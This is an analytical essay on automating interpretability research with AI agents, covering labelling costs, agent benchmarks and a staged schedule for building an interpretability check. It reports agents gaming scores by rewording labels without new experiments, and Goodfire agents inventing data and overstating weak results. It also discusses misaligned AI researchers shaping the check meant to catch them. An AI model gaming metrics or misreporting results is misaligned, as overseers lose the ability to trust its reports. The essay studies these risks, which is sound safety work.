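In May 2023, OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* presented GPT-4's explanations of all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2. GPT-4 saw passages that activated a neuron and wrote a short explanation. It then used the explanation to predict the neuron's activity on other text, and the explanation's score measured how well the predictions matched the actual activity. Just over 1,000 explanations, about one in 300, scored at least 0.8. People wrote better explanations than GPT-4, and the method worked worse on larger models.

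The price then fell quickly. In July 2024 EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, estimated that labelling 1.5 million sparse autoencoder features in GPT-2 would cost $1,300 with an open model or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Earlier methods would have cost about $200,000. Most of the money can go on checking the labels. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025), labelling 540 features of a small Llama model cost about $50, with $5 spent on writing the labels and $45 on scoring them.

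Labels that score well can still be bad. In *Automating interpretability with agents*, Parkhamchuk and Payne read the first 50 labels that EleutherAI's software produced for one layer of a small Google model, and judged that 19 (38%) had failed. Seven were too broad or too narrow. Another seven described the text that activates a feature when the feature seemed mainly to influence the next token. Two were wrong and three were hard to read. With only 50 labels, the true failure rate could be between about a quarter and a half.

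They then built an agent that, like a human researcher, could invent test sentences, change a feature's activity, watch the output and revise the label. On 27 features, the agent averaged 81.6%, the ordinary software 83.8% and human experts 67.6%.

The experts probably did better work than their score suggests. The software gave one feature the label "The phrase 'so far'". An expert noticed that the feature also responds to "thus far" and "to date", and included them in the label. When a model used each label to predict which sentences would activate the feature, the short label scored 97.5% and the fuller one 59%. Parkhamchuk and Payne think the qualifications made the scoring model's predictions worse. As they revised the agent's instructions, its labels came to resemble the software's, because labels in that style scored higher. On one feature, the agent reworded its label 45 times to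 gain about 2%, without running another experiment.

The agent cost between $0.39 and $1.70 per feature. At those prices, labelling the 30 million features Anthropic found in Claude 3 Sonnet would cost $12 million to $51 million. A large developer could afford that, but the labels would score no better than cheaper ones, and nobody would know how many were wrong.

### Agents that run experiments

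To explain a circuit, researchers have to work out what each part contributes to a result, which has usually taken several people a long time. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) gave this job to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.1 and compared its explanations of six circuits with those published by human researchers. For each component, the agent ran 14 experiments or other tool calls on average, over four or five rounds of forming and testing hypotheses.

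The agent's explanations were competitive with the experts'. But Claude did about as well when the researchers gave it a fixed set of results and asked for an explanation in one go, so the extra autonomy brought no clear gain. Claude had also memorised at least one of the circuits, which completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". It could list that circuit's components and their roles without any experimental data.

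The published explanations were not always right. Researchers had described one component as attending to the previous token, but in a test on 150 texts, it attended most to that token only 42% of the time. Scoring an agent on how well it agreed with the researchers would have penalised it for noticing this.

In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) avoided both problems by using 84 small models whose circuits researchers had designed in advance. Their agent had to assign each of 163 components to one of five roles, explain what each component did and work out the model's task. The best underlying model got 79% of the roles right, compared with 44% for always guessing the most common role. The best result for describing the task was 83%, but explanations of individual components scored at most 0.59 out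 of 1. The stronger models usually formed sensible hypotheses but then failed to test them properly. With GPT-5.4, only 52% of the agent's attempts to run code succeeded.

Newer models have the same weakness. In *SAEScientist-Bench*, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) asked ten agents to search more than 131,000 features for the one that best represented a given concept. The best agent scored 65.8 overall, while features chosen by experts scored 85.6. Agents were nearly as good as the experts at finding features that separated the concept from similar text (92.9 against 98.9), but much worse at finding features that made the model write about the concept when amplified (31.5 against 57.8). The steering comparison may favour the experts a little, because some of their features came from a public collection made for steering.

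Some of the agents' work was good. When Claude Opus 5 was looking for a feature for cats, it tested a candidate on "Copycat killer" and "Catalytic converter", found that the candidate responded to the letters "cat", and rejected it. But when looking for a Portuguese feature, the same model submitted one that responded more strongly to its own English test sentence (4.50) than to the Portuguese one (3.81). A researcher who reads the measurements can catch this error in seconds. In a check of a model's honesty, people who read only the agent's conclusion could miss the same kind of error.

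*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, concludes that current tools such as activation oracles don't clearly help interpretability agents. AuditBench's results on the hardest models agree with this conclusion.

Reviewing agents' experiments is substantial work. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) applied a checklist to interpretability projects by people and by agents. Overall pass rates were similar, 78.9% for people's work and about 75% for agents', but the agents' projects failed every check for statistical significance, while 60% of the human ones passed. Open-ended projects took 2.3 hours each to evaluate.

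In the talk *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, the computer scientist Chenhao Tan argues that automation won't advance the field unless researchers also automate some of the evaluation, and that they don't yet have the tools to check the agents that would do it. Goodfire's *You and Your Research Agent* calls human verification the main bottleneck. Goodfire's agents sometimes invented data when a bug stopped them from getting real results, or described a weak result as "meaningful signal". Goodfire still found them useful. In one test, an agent searching a genetics model rediscovered a feature that the company's researchers had already published.

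### From cheaper tasks to a speed-up factor

All these results concern accuracy or price, and none compares how long a team takes to finish interpretability research with and without agents. METR's estimate for Anthropic covers AI capabilities in general, so it doesn't provide that comparison either.

A large saving on one task may barely affect the whole. If AI speeds up a share $q$ of the labour by a factor $k$ and leaves the rest alone, the speed-up factor for all of it is

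$$a=\frac{1}{(1-q)+q/k}.$$

Suppose labelling is 10% of the labour in interpretability and agents could do it instantly. The research would then go only 1.11 times faster. For $a$ to reach 4, agents would have to do at least three quarters of the labour, even if they did it instantly.

A developer could measure this with a fairly small experiment. It could take 40 similar interpretability tasks, randomly assign half to people with agents and half to people without, and record all the hours spent, including those spent reviewing and repairing the agents' work. The result would apply only to tasks of that kind, but it would be much better than a guess based on the price of labels.

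### A schedule with invented numbers

An illustrative model shows how large the speed-up would have to be. Suppose a developer has 100 researchers, and building a usable interpretability check takes 2,400 person-months of human work. Suppose also that building automated researchers takes 1,200 person-months, and that they then speed up interpretability work by a factor of $a$. First assume constant returns, so that twice as many people finish in half the time.

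If all 100 people work on interpretability first, the check is ready in month 24 and the automated researchers are ready in month 36. If the developer automates first, the researchers are ready in month 12 and the check takes another $24/a$ months. With $a=4$, the check is ready in month 18. With $a=1.5$, it is ready in month 28, four months later than if nobody had built the automated researchers.

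Automation first delivers the check sooner only if the time it saves on interpretability exceeds the time it takes to build the researchers. If $I$ is the interpretability workload and $R$ the automation workload, the condition is

$$\frac{R}{I}<1-\frac{1}{a}.$$

Here $R/I$ is 0.5, so $a$ has to be more than 2.

This leaves out human verification. If verifying the agents' interpretability work takes a share $v$ of the labour the work would originally have needed, the effective speed-up is $1/(1/a+v)$. With $a=4$ and $v=1/4$, it falls to 2, which only breaks even. Faster agents bring diminishing gains, because with $v=1/4$ the effective speed-up can never exceed 4. If verification took half the original labour, automating first could never break even in this example, however fast the agents were.

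| Speed-up factor $a$ | Check ready, no verification | Check ready, verification takes a quarter of the original labour | Months of AI research before the check, with verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Month 28 | Month 34 | 22 |
| 2 | Month 24 | Month 30 | 18 |
| 4 | Month 18 | Month 24 | 12 |
| 10 | Month 14.4 | Month 20.4 | 8.4 |

The last column shows how many months the developer uses AI researchers without an interpretability check on them, which is zero when interpretability comes first. At $a=4$ with verification, the check is ready in month 24 in either order, but if automation comes first, the developer relies for 12 months on AI researchers that might be misaligned and that would be helping to build the check meant to catch them.

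By taking that risk, the developer has both the check and the automated researchers in month 24. With interpretability first, it would not have both until month 36. Whether the extra year of automated research is worth the risk depends on how much of that research people can verify and how likely the automated researchers are to be misaligned.

Splitting the staff doesn't help under constant returns. If 50 people work on each programme, the automated researchers are ready in month 24, when half the interpretability work remains. Even with $a=4$ and no verification, the check is ready in month 27, later than if everyone worked on one programme first, whichever it was.

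### When a team can't use everyone

Constant returns are unrealistic for a research programme, because a new field has few experienced supervisors and some experiments can't start until others finish. If each programme can absorb only 50 people, interpretability alone takes 48 months, and the other 50 researchers could spend that time building automated researchers without delaying the check.

If both programmes run at the same time, the automated researchers are ready in month 24, when the interpretability team has done 1,200 of its 2,400 person-months. With a speed-up of $a=2$, the rest takes 12 months and the check is ready in month 36, a year sooner than with interpretability alone. Any speed-up above 1 makes it ready sooner than interpretability alone would. If automation goes first and the interpretability places are left empty until it is done, the check isn't ready until month 48.

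The 50 people who built the automated researchers are also free from month 24. Verifying the remaining interpretability work takes a quarter of the labour originally needed to do it, or 300 person-months, so 25 people can finish in the 12 months available. This assumes that verification doesn't need the same scarce experts, which is doubtful if only someone who could have designed an experiment can tell whether it is misleading. The other 25 could plant errors in the agents' work to see whether reviewers catch them, or build misaligned models to test the check.

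The answer therefore depends heavily on whether interpretability has as many people as it can use. If it has too few, moving some of them to automation delays interpretability until the speed-up from automation makes up for the loss. If it has enough, working on both at the same time is clearly better.

Other teams may also do most of the work of building automated researchers. OpenAI wants an automated AI researcher for the whole company, so its safety staff may only have to adapt it. If adapting it takes 240 person-months instead of 1,200, the ratio $R/I$ drops to 0.1 and automating first is better with any effective speed-up above 1.11. The order then depends much less on labour and much more on whether the developer can trust the automated researcher.

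### Early work and late work

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord considers a more general version of the problem. He argues that people foresee distant problems poorly, so specific research done early often turns out to be aimed at the wrong thing. He thought such research could plausibly have less than a tenth of the expected value it would have later. Some kinds of work are worth more early, possibly ten times as much: choosing a better direction, lasting self-improvement and anything that increases the labour available later.

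This seems to favour automating first, because automated researchers would increase the labour available later. Google DeepMind's disappointment with sparse autoencoders also fits Ord's warning about early research, though the team could only learn of the problem by doing the work. Ord allows for this, saying that some specialist research has to come early to find out which parts of a problem matter.

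Ord also warned that a movement that grows too fast may change its core values. He was writing about people, but the concern applies more directly to AI systems that do research, because their values are what the check is supposed to reveal. Extra labour is worth ten times as much only if it does what the people directing it want.

Ord's other argument for starting early is serial depth. Some projects have many stages that must be done in order, just as workers can't build a skyscraper's tenth floor before the ninth, however many of them there are. A check might need a tool, then tests on planted faults, then tests on several new models. If those stages take at least nine months however many agents work on them, a developer that automates first can't have the check before month 21. Ord was least certain of this effect, and he was planning over decades. Over two or three years, serial depth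 matters more and the danger of misjudging a distant problem matters less.

### Short timelines

In the model, with $a=4$ and no verification, the check is finished in month 18 if automation comes first and in month 24 if interpretability comes first. People who expect powerful AI soon often conclude that there is no time to finish interpretability by hand, but the model supports this only if powerful AI arrives in the six months between those dates, because neither order has a finished check before month 18 and both have one after month 24.

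Automating first also leaves a developer with less interpretability work done if the deadline comes very early. After 12 months, it has automated researchers but no progress on interpretability, while a developer that started with interpretability is halfway to a check. The developer that automated first catches up in month 16 with $a=4$, but only in month 24 with $a=2$. If a half-built check has some value, as Amodei thinks, very short timelines are a reason to start on interpretability at once.

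In *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that nobody knows when AI will begin to transform the world, and that people should plan for a wide range of dates. If a developer thought the transformation was equally likely to begin in any month of the next five years, it would give a 10% chance to it beginning in the six months when the developer would have a check if it had automated research first, but not if it had put interpretability first. That is a fairly small advantage for automating first to weigh against six months of using AI researchers without a check, though the developer would also get its automated researchers earlier.

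Automation can also bring the deadline forward. Suppose powerful AI would arrive in month 30 at the present pace. If the developer finishes its automated researchers in month 12 and they double the pace of capabilities research, the remaining 18 months of progress take nine, and powerful AI arrives in month 21. A check due in month 24 would then be three months late instead of six months early, though one due in month 18 would still come in time.

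The developer could prevent this by using its automated researchers only for safety, but it would face heavy commercial pressure to use them for other work too. If competitors are about to build similar researchers, the deadline moves whatever one developer does, which weakens the argument for holding back.

### Slowing down, and who gets the chips

Slowing development gives interpretability researchers more time, and they can do more with it if the delay comes once automated researchers are speeding up their work. A delay of six weeks, about as long as Anthropic's postponement of its next model, gives 100 people roughly 150 person-months, or 6% of the interpretability workload in the example. If automated researchers are already multiplying the team's work by four, the same delay gives the equivalent of 600 person-months, or 25%.

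This is a good argument for saving some willingness to pause until AI labour is available. But in a late pause, the company would be holding back a more valuable product, and most of the extra labour would come from AI researchers that had not yet passed the check. An early pause is less productive but doesn't require trusting them.

The speed-up factor $a$ also depends on how much computing power interpretability gets. When 100 people do the work of 400, AI is contributing the equivalent of 300 researchers. Suppose that contribution is proportional to computing power. If interpretability gets half the planned amount, $a$ falls from 4 to 2.5 and the check slips from month 18 to month 21.6. With a third, $a$ falls to 2 and the advantage over doing interpretability first disappears.

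A developer that chooses automation first because it expects a large speed-up has to commit computing power to interpretability in advance. OpenAI's 20% pledge shows that a percentage alone is too vague. The developer should specify how much computing power interpretability gets each quarter, whether that amount grows with the company's total, and who can take it away.

Developers could also reduce the amount of interpretability work. *Interpretability as Alignment* (Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu, 2025) argues for designing models that people can inspect, with separable modules, sparse activity and permanent records of internal states. If such a design cut the interpretability workload in the example by a third, to 1,600 person-months, people could finish the check in month 16, and automating first would finish sooner only with a speed-up of more than 4. Sengupta and colleagues admit that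 these constraints trade off against raw capability. They don't measure how much work the constraints would save, so a developer would have to test this on a small model before relying on it.

### A staged order

Developers don't have to give AI all of the research at once. They can begin with tasks that people can verify and expand from there as their checks improve:

1. Before moving staff, the developer measures the speed-up on real interpretability tasks and counts the false alarms its existing checks raise on ordinary models. Both measurements are examples of what Ord calls course setting, which is worth most when it comes early.
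2. People and AI then work on interpretability together, and agents do only tasks with results that people can test. The rest of the staff build automated researchers, up to the number that each programme can use.
3. Once reviewers reliably catch errors planted in the agents' work, agents may also propose experiments and interpret results within interpretability. People review a random sample in full, and repeat any experiment that the check will depend on.
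4. Other alignment research that people can't fully verify waits until the check has reached the accuracy chosen in advance, on the model that will do the work.

Several interpretability tasks suit the second stage. Agents can label features if people test the labels on new text and by changing the features' activity. They can practise explaining circuits on models like Khan and colleagues', where a right answer exists. Haklay and colleagues offer a test for cases where it doesn't. If an agent claims that two components do the same job, researchers can swap the relevant weights between them and measure how much the model's output changes. Researchers don't need a human explanation for comparison, but the test can only show whether the components are interchangeable, not whether the agent has described their job correctly.

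Agents can run a detection tool and report its output, but they should not decide what it means when the tool finds nothing wrong, because whether the model is safe is a fuzzy judgement. The developer should also keep at least one detection tool away from the agents building the check, so that a misaligned agent can't adapt its work to every test it will face.

This caution delays the check. In the example where each programme can use 50 people, if people can verify only half of the remaining interpretability work and $a=2$ applies to that half alone, the effective speed-up is 1.33. The check is then ready in month 42 instead of month 36, which is still six months earlier than with interpretability alone. AI researchers work for 18 months before the check is ready. Nobody has to trust a result that people can't test, but the AI researchers would still need tight access restrictions during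 that time.

### Signs that the order is wrong

A plan to do interpretability first is going wrong if the estimate of the work left doesn't shrink. A developer that expected to need 2,400 person-months should have about 1,200 left after a year with 100 people. If it still expects to need 2,400, the plan has no finishing date. Publications and readable features are poor measures of progress. A better one is how often the check detects faults in models trained to hide them, measured again on each new model. If this rate drops back with every new model, people are falling behind and may need AI labour to keep up.

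Waiting also fails if only the safety teams do it. A company might forbid AI-run alignment research until a check exists, while its other teams use AI researchers to build the next model. The rule would then slow safety work and leave most of the danger in place.

A developer that automates first should measure the speed-up, counting reviewers' time, and compare it with the break-even value, which was 2 in the first example. If the speed-up has stayed below that value for a few months and isn't rising, moving people back to interpretability will probably deliver the check sooner. The same applies if the check's expected date slips by a month every month.

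A growing backlog of unreviewed results is a less clear warning. Goodfire points out that unreviewed experiments don't hold up related work, unlike unreviewed code that everyone has to build on. The backlog becomes dangerous when later experiments, or the check itself, start to depend on those results. Another bad sign is that scores improve but results on harder tests don't, for instance if feature labels predict activations better every month but the features remain no better at changing what the model writes.

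A staged order is most likely to fail gradually. For example, someone may reclassify a task as verifiable because the review queue is long, or reviewers may start reading summaries instead of repeating experiments. To catch this, the developer can record what share of the agents' results people have tested and how many planted errors reviewers find. If either number falls for two quarters in a row while the check's sensitivity stays flat, the developer is handing over work faster than it is learning to check it, and should take some back.
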